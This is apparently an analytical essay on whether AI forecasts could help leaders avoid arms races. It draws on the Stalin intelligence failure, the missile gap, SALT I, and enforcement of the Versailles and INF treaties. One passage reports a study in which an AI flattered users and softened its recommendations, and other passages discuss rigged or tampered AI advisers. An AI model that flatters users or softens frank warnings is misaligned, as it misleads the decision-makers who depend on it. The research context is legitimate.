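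Stalin's subordinates made it easier for him to be wrong. On 20 March the head of military intelligence, Filipp Golikov, sent him a report that outlined the German plan fairly accurately. But Golikov concluded that rumours of war that spring were probably disinformation from British or even German intelligence. Stalin's police had shot several of Golikov's predecessors.

Another accurate report would probably not have changed Stalin's mind. He might have listened to a source that neither feared him nor had an interest in deceiving him, which a well-designed AI system could in principle be. But he would still have needed a way to respond that he did not expect to start a war. Stalin was an extreme case. Advisers to elected leaders can be franker because they risk their careers rather than their lives, although the CIA's retreat in 1967 shows that advisers can back down even when their lives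 are not at risk.

### What changes when the adviser is an AI

Leaders would have new reasons to doubt an AI adviser, even though it has no career to protect. They can ask a human analyst which sources support a claim and judge how well the analyst answers, but an AI system's explanation may not describe how it reached its forecast.

Leaders may also suspect that the company that built the system, or a rival that broke into it, has shaped the results. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate advanced AI systems. Suspicion of tampering can greatly reduce the value of a correct warning. Suppose a government thinks a race has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and its AI system then predicts one. An honest system would predict catastrophe 90 percent of the time if one was coming and 10 percent of the time if not,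 so its warning should raise the government's estimate to about 69 percent. A system rigged to predict catastrophe in either case would give the government no reason to change its estimate.

If the government is sure the system is honest, it should raise its estimate to 69 percent. If it sees a one-in-five chance that someone has rigged the system, it should raise the estimate to 45 percent, and if it sees a one-in-two chance, to only 30 percent. Even if the honest version were perfectly accurate, a government with that one-in-two suspicion should raise its estimate only to 33 percent. Past a certain point, developers would do more good by proving that nobody has tampered with the system than by improving its forecasts.

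AI systems also tend to flatter their users. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 572 people. Some had to decide how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity, after talking to ChatGPT, another participant or nobody. The AI endorsed the user's plans in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. When the researchers asked the AI to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount to a user, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers suggested. An AI that gives a frank forecast in testing may therefore soften it in conversation with a president who wants to race.

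In the same experiment, people rated the AI considerably more trustworthy than the human advisers, but average donations did not differ significantly among the three groups. Leaders might likewise trust an AI's advice without changing their decisions.

Governments will probably have several AI systems to choose from, and these may give different assessments. The US and Chinese governments would each prefer a system built in their own country. Officials within one government could consult several models and quote whichever supports their position. Leaders have always been able to choose among human experts, but consulting another AI takes only minutes.

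Finally, nobody is accountable for an AI's mistakes in the way that officials are accountable for their own. A senior analyst who signs an estimate can lose their job if it is wrong, which gives leaders some reason to take it seriously. A government could have an official sign the AI's assessment, but a cautious official would refuse to sign a conclusion that nobody could explain.

### How people weigh machine advice

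*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal version 2024) reports the main early experiment on this question in national security. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aeroplane belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experiment tested for automation bias, which means relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion, which means ignoring a machine that deserves more trust.

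People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after receiving its advice 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among people with a little more background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer was not always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right.

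Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent. This suggests that military training can reduce excessive trust in AI, although the cadets took the test three years after the public and already knew more about AI.

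Both groups failed to switch after correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, but acknowledge that some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer. Judging by the number of trials, the count also appears to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it.

Recognising an aeroplane is also very different from deciding whether to slow a national AI programme. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) came closer to that kind of decision with a survey experiment on officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations, so they neither accepted nor rejected it outright. But none of these experiments tested a leader who had a policy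 to defend.

### The danger of too much trust

Armed forces already use a great deal of machine advice. Kahn and colleagues report that in the war against Iran in 2026, American commanders relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, to make in minutes decisions that once took hours or days. Such a system helps commanders do what they already want to do. Giving up a lead because of an AI forecast is much harder, so a government might trust AI too much in battle and too little in deciding whether to race.

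Rejecting a correct automated assessment or trusting a wrong one can kill people. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. In 2003 two accidents involving Patriot missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these partly to the missiles' automated tracking and identification systems, and to a habit of relying on the automatic settings.

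Too much trust in AI assessments could also undermine an agreement to limit AI. Suppose an AI monitor catches 95 percent of violations and wrongly reports a violation in 5 percent of cases where none occurred. If one case in 20 is a violation, half of the monitor's alarms will be false. A government that treated each alarm as proof would often restart the race against a rival that had complied.

Speed makes AI-generated assessments harder to check. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces hope to use AI to act faster than their adversaries, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on its recommendations. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affect their users' judgement. A former senior Pentagon official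 suggested that this might be because of the urgency of deploying the tools.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The warnings of 2026 came from people, but how leaders responded gives some idea of how they would treat an unwelcome forecast from an AI system. In September, after Amodei called for slower development, President Trump said that the country needed only a smart president to rein in AI, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

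VOA reports that at a summit in Shenzhen that month, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, because such rules would destroy its potential. He called the technology "almost completely good", but said it had some bad elements and "we have to watch it". He had evidently heard that AI could be dangerous. He said he rejected regulation because the benefits were too great to lose and existing leadership could handle the risks. A more detailed forecast might change his view of the risks, but it would not by itself convince him that regulation would sacrifice less of the technology's potential.

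Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded to Wang's essay by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She asked how many more warnings lawmakers needed. Critics who think the leading companies want to protect their profits distrust such warnings, much as Stalin distrusted Churchill's. In both cases, the source could have had a selfish motive and still been right. A forecast from one of these companies' own AI systems would arouse the same suspicion.

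In April 2025 Xi called for China to redouble its efforts despite the risks he acknowledged, which shows that a government can accept that AI is dangerous and still decide to go faster. He spoke before the warnings of 2026, so his call is not evidence of how Beijing received them. According to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Xi and Trump agreed during their meeting in China that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but the two governments did not include this in any written statement. Neither would give up much by keeping to it, because neither has an obvious interest in handing its army to a machine, whereas a limit on development would require each to give up something it wants.

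### How leaders might come to trust AI assessments

People who are more hopeful about AI advice expect leaders to trust it once it has a record of being right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI model, which the researchers had told to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model with a perfect record persuaded them 67 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the accurate model persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the inaccurate one 48 percent, so a good record earned no extra trust.

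A government cannot check an AI system's forecast of whether a race will end in catastrophe until it is too late. It could test the system on questions that will be settled within months, such as how many chips a rival will produce or when a company will release its next model. Accurate forecasts would show that the system can predict developments in the industry, but they would be weaker evidence that it can predict an event that has never happened.

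A successful warning can also damage the forecaster's record. If a government acts on a prediction of attack and the enemy backs down, the prediction looks wrong. An apparent false alarm makes the next warning harder to act on, even when it is unclear whether the enemy ever meant to attack. In May 1973 Israel partly mobilised against an Egyptian attack that did not come, which strengthened the position of intelligence chiefs who had thought war unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked that October, and Israel mobilised too late.

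Joint testing could ease the suspicion that someone has rigged the system. American and Chinese experts could each supply past cases with known outcomes, which the developers had not seen, and check the system's answers together. The West Point experiment is somewhat encouraging, because cadets changed their answers almost twice as often (8.5 percent of the time versus 4.6 percent) when the researchers described an adviser as thoroughly tested. The description made almost no difference in the comparison group from the general public, so people may need training before they give test results enough weight.

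Governments could also make AI assessments a regular part of their work, so that nobody has to ask for an unwelcome one. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) describes a trial in which climate scientists prepared a report with an AI assistant. Afterwards, 69 percent said they partly trusted the assistant, 31 percent did not trust it and nobody trusted it fully, but several wanted to keep using it. They valued how quickly it found evidence, which they could then check themselves. The trial was small, and the scientists had no political stake in the answer.

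Leaders can learn to ignore a dissenting report if it is routine, as Betts foresaw. After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to challenge its prevailing views, but Hamas still surprised Israel in October 2023. The timing of assessments may matter more than whether they are routine. If Rovner is right, leaders should commission them before announcing a policy, when a contrary finding is less embarrassing and leaders have less reason to press for a different one.

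Leaders may find evidence they can examine themselves more persuasive than a probability. In August 1962 the director of the CIA, John McCone, suspected that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, but his analysts thought it unlikely. On 16 October President Kennedy saw photographs of the missile sites and accepted that McCone had been right. If an AI system located a hidden data centre, a government could likewise check the finding with satellite images. Leaders could not check a forecast of catastrophe this way, because the event would not have happened yet.

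## The missile gap: a corrected estimate and a continued buildup

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) much faster than the United States and might soon be able to destroy most American bombers in a surprise attack. By September 1961 US intelligence agencies had found that this "missile gap" did not exist. American leaders accepted the correction, but the United States still built 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs, and the Soviet Union later overtook it in number of ICBMs.

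### Counting missiles nobody had seen

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs ready by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. The true figure for mid-1961 was four, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

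Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history for the CIA, reports that the agency's analysts accepted this as fact. Fearon's theory predicts this kind of bluffing about private information, but the bluff backfired because it gave the Americans a reason to build missiles that Khrushchev could not yet match.

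The table shows the main forecasts of operational Soviet launchers and the US Air Force's forecasts, which were usually the highest. The February 1960 forecasts come from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960). The agencies could not agree on a forecast in August 1960, so the table gives the CIA's, which comes from its *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

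| Date of estimate | Soviet launchers in mid-1961 | Soviet launchers in mid-1963 | Air Force figure for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 | No forecast | No forecast |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 | 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 | 91 |

In the August 1960 estimate, the army and navy expected only 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. The air force ran America's bombers and ICBMs and competed with the other two services for money, so each service's forecast suited its interests. Parkinson and Potter write that the estimate's 36 dissenting footnotes supported the services' short-term interests. Garthoff mainly blames the overestimates on a lack of information and a habit of assuming the worst, which analysts thought more prudent than optimism.

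The agencies also disagreed about how to interpret the lack of evidence. In April 1960 a working group finished reviewing about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the Soviet test range at Tyuratam. CIA analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles might need up to 500,000 construction workers, and they saw no sign of such an effort. The air force concluded that the United States was looking in the wrong places. Its reasoning resembled later American reasoning about Iraq, which attributed the failure to find anything to Iraq's skill at hiding.

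Politicians had their own reasons to believe in the gap. Kennedy used it against Eisenhower's administration in his 1960 presidential campaign. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that the CIA's projections had been falling since 1957.

### Satellites, a spy and an explosion

In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite returned a capsule of film. It had photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. Its pictures showed no missile sites, but a second mission in December photographed one at Plesetsk, in northern Russia.

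Between these two missions, a new Soviet missile exploded at Tyuratam and killed the head of the Soviet missile forces. American analysts pieced together what had happened from spies' reports and an unusual number of flights to the test range. Later tests confirmed that the Soviets were developing a second generation of ICBMs, which helped explain why they had deployed so few of the first. The first-generation missile was huge, needed elaborate support facilities and could not be kept fueled for long.

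In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, told his contacts that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to create the impression of a tremendous ICBM programme when there was hardly any programme. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles.

By September, satellite photographs had revealed three missile complexes under construction. The revised estimate, number 11-8/1-61, put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). That was still a little high, but its forecast of 75 to 125 for mid-1963 proved correct. The air force dissented again, partly because it argued that Moscow's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial missile force.

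The correction became public in October, when the deputy secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union had used.

### From 540 missiles to 1,000

Eisenhower's last budget, in January 1961, planned for 540 Minuteman missiles and 19 submarines, each carrying 16 Polaris missiles. In March Kennedy raised the number of submarines to 29 and doubled the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. The revised estimate was still six months away, but Kennedy's secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, had already told reporters privately that he saw no missile gap.

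The programmes kept growing after the September estimate. McNamara's budgets raised the approved number of Minuteman missiles to 800 in January 1962, 950 a year later and 1,000 in 1964. He had considered 1,200 or more, but late in 1964 he decided to stop at 1,000. The Polaris force grew to 41 submarines with 656 missiles.

The next table shows what the two countries had in service in the middle of each year. The American ICBM totals include older missiles, and most of the figures after 1963 are approximate.

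| Year | American ICBMs | American submarine missiles | Soviet ICBM launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | A few dozen | 80 | 4 |
| 1963 | About 400 | About 200 | 91 |
| 1965 | About 850 | Nearly 500 | 209 |
| 1967 | 1,054 | 656 | About 570 |
| 1971 | 1,054 | 656 | About 1,450 |

### Bargaining, superiority and humiliation

In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the political scientist Desmond Ball concluded that the number of American missiles came from bargaining among the White House, the Pentagon, the armed services and Congress rather than from any calculation of military need. Air force leaders wanted thousands of Minuteman missiles, while some White House advisers thought a few hundred would be enough. In a story told by the journalist David Halberstam, Kennedy asked McNamara why he wanted 950 missiles if 450 would do as well, and McNamara answered that 950 was the smallest number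 he could take to Congress without being murdered.

Bargaining explains why the figure was round and why it did not fall when the estimate did. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap and would have found it hard to offer Congress fewer missiles than Eisenhower had planned. But the new estimate may have kept the total down. If the agencies had still been predicting 400 Soviet launchers by 1963, McNamara would have had more trouble refusing the air force the thousands of missiles it wanted.

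Some American officials also wanted superiority for its own sake. In 1961 and 1962 the administration was interested in being able to destroy Soviet missiles and bombers in a war, and a small Soviet force made that goal look attainable. Accurate information could therefore strengthen the case for a buildup. McNamara later turned away from this goal, partly because the air force could use it to argue for endless increases.

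Coe and Vaynman reply that a belief in superiority cannot by itself explain the lack of an agreement, because a government that wants superiority should still want to spend as little as possible on it. But an agreement that preserved American superiority at a lower cost would have required Moscow to accept permanent inferiority. The Soviet Union rejected President Johnson's January 1964 proposal to freeze strategic missiles and bombers. The freeze would have preserved a large American lead and also required some inspection, so it is unclear from the refusal which of the two mattered more to Moscow.

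Soviet leaders had good reason to resent their weaker position once Gilpatric made it public. In 1961 they had roughly 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe, and very few that could reach the United States. Putting medium-range missiles in Cuba in 1962 was a quick way to narrow that gap, and Garthoff argues that the crisis came from Soviet weakness. After Moscow withdrew the missiles, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again.

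The large Soviet buildup began a few years later, when a third generation of ICBMs was ready. The humiliation in Cuba probably contributed, but Soviet designers had started work on some of these missiles before the crisis. Domestic politics mattered too. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* explains that Khrushchev had paid for missiles by cutting conventional forces, which angered the Soviet military. The leaders who overthrew him in 1964 spent more on both.

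### What the satellites could not photograph

In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, McNamara explained the American buildup differently. He said that planners in 1961 knew the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs, but they also knew it could build many more and could not be sure that it would not, so they prepared for the worst plausible case. He added that the United States would not have needed such a large force if it had known more about Soviet plans.

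If McNamara was right, the missile gap is weaker evidence for skeptics than it appears, because the Americans had corrected their estimate of Soviet forces but still lacked the information that mattered most. The September 1961 estimate partly supports him, because the agencies gave no figure for any date after mid-1963. They had not yet worked out what the new evidence meant for later Soviet plans.

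But the agencies did estimate how fast the Soviet Union could build, and their figures make McNamara's explanation less convincing. They thought it could add 100 or possibly 150 launchers a year from about 1963. Starting from their highest forecast of 125, the faster rate would have brought the total to 575 by mid-1966. Eisenhower's plan already provided for 844 Minuteman and Polaris missiles, plus older missiles and hundreds of bombers. The agencies also believed they would detect new Soviet launch complexes under construction, which took at least 18 months to build. McNamara could have waited for signs of a large Soviet programme before approving all his increases.

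A cautious planner could answer that the important number was how many missiles would survive a surprise attack. If each of 575 Soviet missiles destroyed one American missile, none of Eisenhower's 540 Minuteman missiles would be left, and the United States would depend on its other forces, mainly the submarines at sea. But it was very unlikely in the 1960s that every Soviet missile would work and hit a well-protected target.

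New evidence did not reverse the American programme either. In March 1963 the agencies had no evidence that the Soviet Union was trying even to match the United States in intercontinental weapons, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11-4-63* (1963). By then McNamara had asked Congress for enough Minuteman missiles to bring the total to 950, and in January 1964 he asked for another 50.

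Some of the information he wanted may not have existed. The agencies wrote in September 1961 that there was "a good chance" Soviet leaders had not yet decided how many missiles to build. Garthoff criticises American analysts for treating Soviet plans as fixed, when those plans depended partly on what the United States did. Even a perfect spy in the Kremlin could have reported only what Soviet leaders intended at the time, and an American buildup might then have changed their minds. To make the future more predictable, the two governments needed an agreement that bound them both.

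Later forecasts of the Soviet ICBM force were too low. In 1965 McNamara said publicly that the Soviet Union had accepted that it had lost the numerical race and was not trying to catch up. According to the CIA, the estimates of the 1960s were too low by about as many launchers as the earlier estimates had been too high. Analysts did not realise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or overtake the United States. They could count silos under construction but not the ones those leaders would order a few years later.

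### The same satellites, a decade later

Satellite photography, which had disproved the missile gap, later made it possible to limit missiles without inspectors. In May 1972, at the end of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements. An interim agreement froze the number of ICBM launchers for five years at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, including those under construction, and also limited submarine missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two missile defense sites, and the two countries later lowered the limit to one.

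Both agreements relied on national technical means, which are satellites and other sensors that a state uses to watch another without its consent. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide what those sensors were meant to detect. Silos and the large radars that guided defensive missiles took a long time to build and were hard to conceal. Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War arms agreements covered only weapons that a state could monitor this way, because inspections would have revealed too much.

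This is good evidence that better information can help end part of an arms race. But the first satellite pictures came almost 12 years before the agreements, and only some of the delay was due to technology. In September 1961, American agencies thought they had good coverage of just over half the areas where Soviet ICBMs were most likely to be. A treaty needed better coverage, which later satellites provided. Moscow also had to accept satellite photography, which it had called illegal spying until it had satellites of its own.

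The balance of forces had to change as well. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had as many ICBMs as the United States, so its leaders could accept a freeze without giving up hope of catching up. American leaders could no longer expect to regain a large lead at a reasonable cost. Relations between the two countries were also improving.

American politics had changed too. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Johnson wanted to avoid a race in missile defences because he was already paying for the Vietnam War and his social programmes. Nixon wanted to build defences, but in August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over the first stage of his Safeguard system, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. Congress, which McNamara had once expected to punish him for buying too few missiles, was now reluctant to pay for missile defence.

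The Senate vote changed the minds of some officials who had wanted to use America's technical lead. The secretary of defence, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, concluded that Congress would not pay for all 12 Safeguard sites in the near future. They then favoured a treaty that would limit Soviet missile defences to what Congress would allow the United States. Other officials supported the treaty because they thought missile defences made nuclear war more likely. The two groups disagreed about the treaty's purpose but could accept similar terms.

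They also disagreed about verification. A total ban on missile defences would have been easier to check, because any test would have been a violation. Laird and Packard wanted the United States to be able to build better defences later, so they preferred a treaty that allowed some testing, even though it increased the risk of undetected Soviet cheating.

The interim agreement also set no limit on the number of warheads per missile, which satellite photographs of silos could not show. The United States had begun fitting its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, and the Soviet Union soon did the same. Monitoring had helped the two sides limit launchers, but they kept competing in warheads, and both added thousands during the 1970s without breaking the launcher limits.

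### Who would keep an AI buildup going?

Budgets, companies and government agencies could also sustain an AI buildup after the original fear of a rival had faded. The American armed forces' reliance on the Maven targeting system in 2026 gives them and their suppliers a reason to want more AI whatever China is doing. AI companies also depend less on government contracts than missile makers did, because they can sell to businesses and the public. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests that a large enough market could keep them racing. An accurate report that China had fallen behind would remove one argument for the buildup, but the customers would remain. The comparison is imperfect because Amodei and other heads of AI companies called for slower development in 2026, whereas air force leaders in the 1960s kept asking for more missiles. But Trump rejects controls mainly because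 of the benefits he expects from superintelligence, and that reason does not depend on China's position in the race.

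## What happens after cheating is detected

The SALT I agreements relied on satellites to reveal cheating but set no penalty for it. The American strategist Fred Iklé had raised this problem a decade earlier in a RAND Corporation study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), and a *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?" (1961). He argued that the risk of being caught deters a state only if the state expects the response to outweigh its gains from cheating.

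### Iklé's argument

Fred Iklé wrote in 1961 that even a very high chance of detection will not deter a state "if it thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts, 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*). He expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought economic sanctions would frighten cautious states more than reckless ones, and that the injured state might drop them to protect other policies that seemed more promising than punishing a violation it could not undo.

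Iklé therefore thought that sanctions would need military measures behind them. A restorative measure only restores the balance that would have existed without the agreement, while a punitive one leaves the cheater worse off than if it had complied. Suppose successful cheating is worth 10 to a state that has a 90 percent chance of being caught. If the injured state always responds but only restores the balance, the cheater gains 1 on average and risks nothing. Iklé described the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If the response also leaves the cheater 10 worse off than if it had complied, it loses 8 on average.

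If the injured state responds to only a third of the violations it detects, the cheater's chance of punishment drops to 30 percent and its expected gain is 4. Perfect detection would lower that gain only to about 3.3, so better monitoring would not deter this cheater unless it also made a response more likely.

Punishment also hurts the state that carries it out. Iklé called it a "double sacrifice", because the injured state has to spend more on defence and risk a more intense arms race.

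### From signal to response

A government has to do several things between the first sign of cheating and an effective response, and someone can stop it each time.

| Step | Who can block it |
|---|---|
| Satellites, spies or inspectors pick up a sign of cheating | The violator, by hiding the activity or obstructing inspectors |
| Analysts conclude that the activity breaks the agreement | Officials who interpret the evidence or the treaty differently |
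| Leaders decide to make an accusation | Leaders who want to protect other negotiations, and intelligence agencies that want to protect their sources |
| Allies and the public accept the accusation | The violator, by denying it and making accusations of its own, and allies who distrust the evidence |
| The government chooses a response and pays for it | Legislators, companies and voters who would bear the cost |
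| The response lasts until the violator gives up its gain | Allies or later governments that lose patience |

Better monitoring helps most with finding and interpreting evidence. It may also persuade allies, but Roberts points out that they can have reasons to remain unpersuaded. In the 1980s the Reagan administration failed to convince many of them that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. By 2001 many friendly governments thought the United States was unreliable at finding and sharing such evidence. Roberts adds that some of them must also find it easier to argue about evidence than to join in punishing someone.

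### Germany after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines. Allied inspectors could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) examines how the Allies enforced these limits. It comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank skeptical of arms control.

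German liaison officers obstructed the inspectors, who still reported in December 1924 that Germany had rebuilt its general staff, was training volunteers, had too much military equipment and had not reorganised its police as the treaty required. Britain thought the treaty too harsh and worried more about a communist takeover in Germany or French domination of Europe. France wanted strict enforcement but felt it could not act without Britain. When the two countries jointly threatened to occupy German territory in 1920 and 1921, Germany met many of their demands.

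The Allies did not keep up this pressure. In October 1925 Britain, France and Germany agreed to the Locarno Pact, which was supposed to guarantee peace in western Europe. Allied troops left the northern Rhineland a few months later, and the inspectors' commissions closed in January 1927 with most of the disputes unresolved. A month earlier, Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, had described Germany's violations to its parliament. The Allies had long known about everything he described except Germany's secret military cooperation with the Soviet Union, and his speech changed nothing.

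Hitler openly rejected the Treaty of Versailles's limits on the German military in March 1935. Three months later, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35 percent the size of its own. In March 1936, German troops entered the Rhineland, which the treaty had demilitarised, and Britain and France only protested.

This is strong evidence for Iklé's argument, although enforcement did achieve something. Germany destroyed almost all its tanks and heavy artillery, and Koch and colleagues find that none of its violations in the 1920s had a dramatic military effect alone, but together they prepared the way for rearmament.

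Poor information also contributed to the failure. There were too few inspectors to check everything, and the arms manufacturer Krupp secretly designed tanks that it called tractors. In 1936 France greatly overestimated German strength. According to Koch and colleagues, historians agree that military action in the Rhineland would have succeeded quickly. An accurate estimate might have made France bolder, but France was also unwilling to act without Britain, which did not want to fight.

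### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed more than 2,600 of them. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes the inspections that made this possible. Inspectors visited missile bases, storage centres and the sites where each side destroyed its missiles, and each country permanently stationed inspectors outside one missile factory in the other. The inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided, and afterwards each side had to rely on national technical means.

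*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* gives the American account of what Russia did next. The treaty allowed a country to test longer-range missiles from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to put them on ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

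The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014. The Obama administration considered economic measures and military responses, but took no public action. Russia denied the charge and made several of its own, including that the United States was putting missile-defence interceptors on land in a type of launcher that could also fire cruise missiles. The treaty's commission for such disputes did not meet to discuss the missile until late 2016.

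In December 2017 the Trump administration announced research on an American missile of the banned range. The Moscow Times (2018) noted that the treaty allowed such research as long as nobody flew the missile. By late 2018 Russia had deployed several battalions of the 9M729. The United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would leave, and the treaty ended that August.

The American withdrawal was restorative in Iklé's sense. It freed the United States to build similar missiles, but it also let Russia keep the ones it had and build more without breaking any treaty. A harsher response might not have worked either, because Moscow had doubts about the treaty itself. The Deep Cuts Commission's *INF Treaty Compliance* reports that Russian critics thought the treaty was unfair, since other countries could aim missiles of this range at Russia but not at the United States. Perkovich suggests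 in *No Losers* that cheating can be a sign that an agreement has come to favour one side, and that preserving the agreement may require adjusting its balance.

### Why a government may hide its proof

Podvig and Woolf believe the United States had convincing evidence that the missile it saw fly from the fixed launcher was the same as the one on the mobile launcher. It shared this evidence with some NATO allies, but never with Russia or the public. American officials insisted that they had told Moscow enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) lists what they said they gave Moscow, including the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies that made the missile and its launcher. These details would have helped Russia identify the missile, but they did not prove that it was illegal.

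The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson have studied what they call the disclosure dilemma. As Coe and Vaynman summarise it, a state that reveals proof of cheating may find future cheating harder to detect, or may weaken other states' reasons to comply. For example, if it publishes an intercepted message, the violator will stop using that channel. If it shows that cheating is common, other members may wonder why they are still keeping the agreement.

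The Office of the Director of National Intelligence claims that Russia kept asking for more information because it wanted to learn how the United States had caught it. But American secrecy also made it easier for Russia to deny the violation. Russia did not acknowledge that the missile existed until Washington published its name in late 2017, and then claimed that it could not fly far enough to break the treaty. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests that the United States may also have said little because the violation was less straightforward than many people had assumed. The accusation depended on comparing two sets of tests, which made it hard to prove with one photograph.

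The best evidence of a secret AI training run might come from a spy inside the laboratory. If a government showed this evidence to its allies, it could lose the spy, but if it kept the evidence secret, it might have to respond alone. Agreed inspections can ease this dilemma. Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that a government can share what it learns from treaty monitoring without exposing its own intelligence sources.

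### Responding to a secret training run

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to limit large training runs, and one discovers that the other has secretly started a forbidden run. The country that discovers the violation has four main ways to respond.

| Response | What it could take from the cheater | What might stop a government from using it |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming its own programme | The lead, if it can catch up | Fear of the race it would restart |
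| Sanctions, such as cutting off chips | Future computing power, but not a finished model | Retaliation, losses to its own companies, and allies that keep trading |
| Sabotage, such as a cyberattack on the data centre | Time, and perhaps the unfinished model | Doubt that it will work, and fear of similar attacks on its own data centres |
| Military force | The data centre, but not copies of the model kept elsewhere | The risk of nuclear war |

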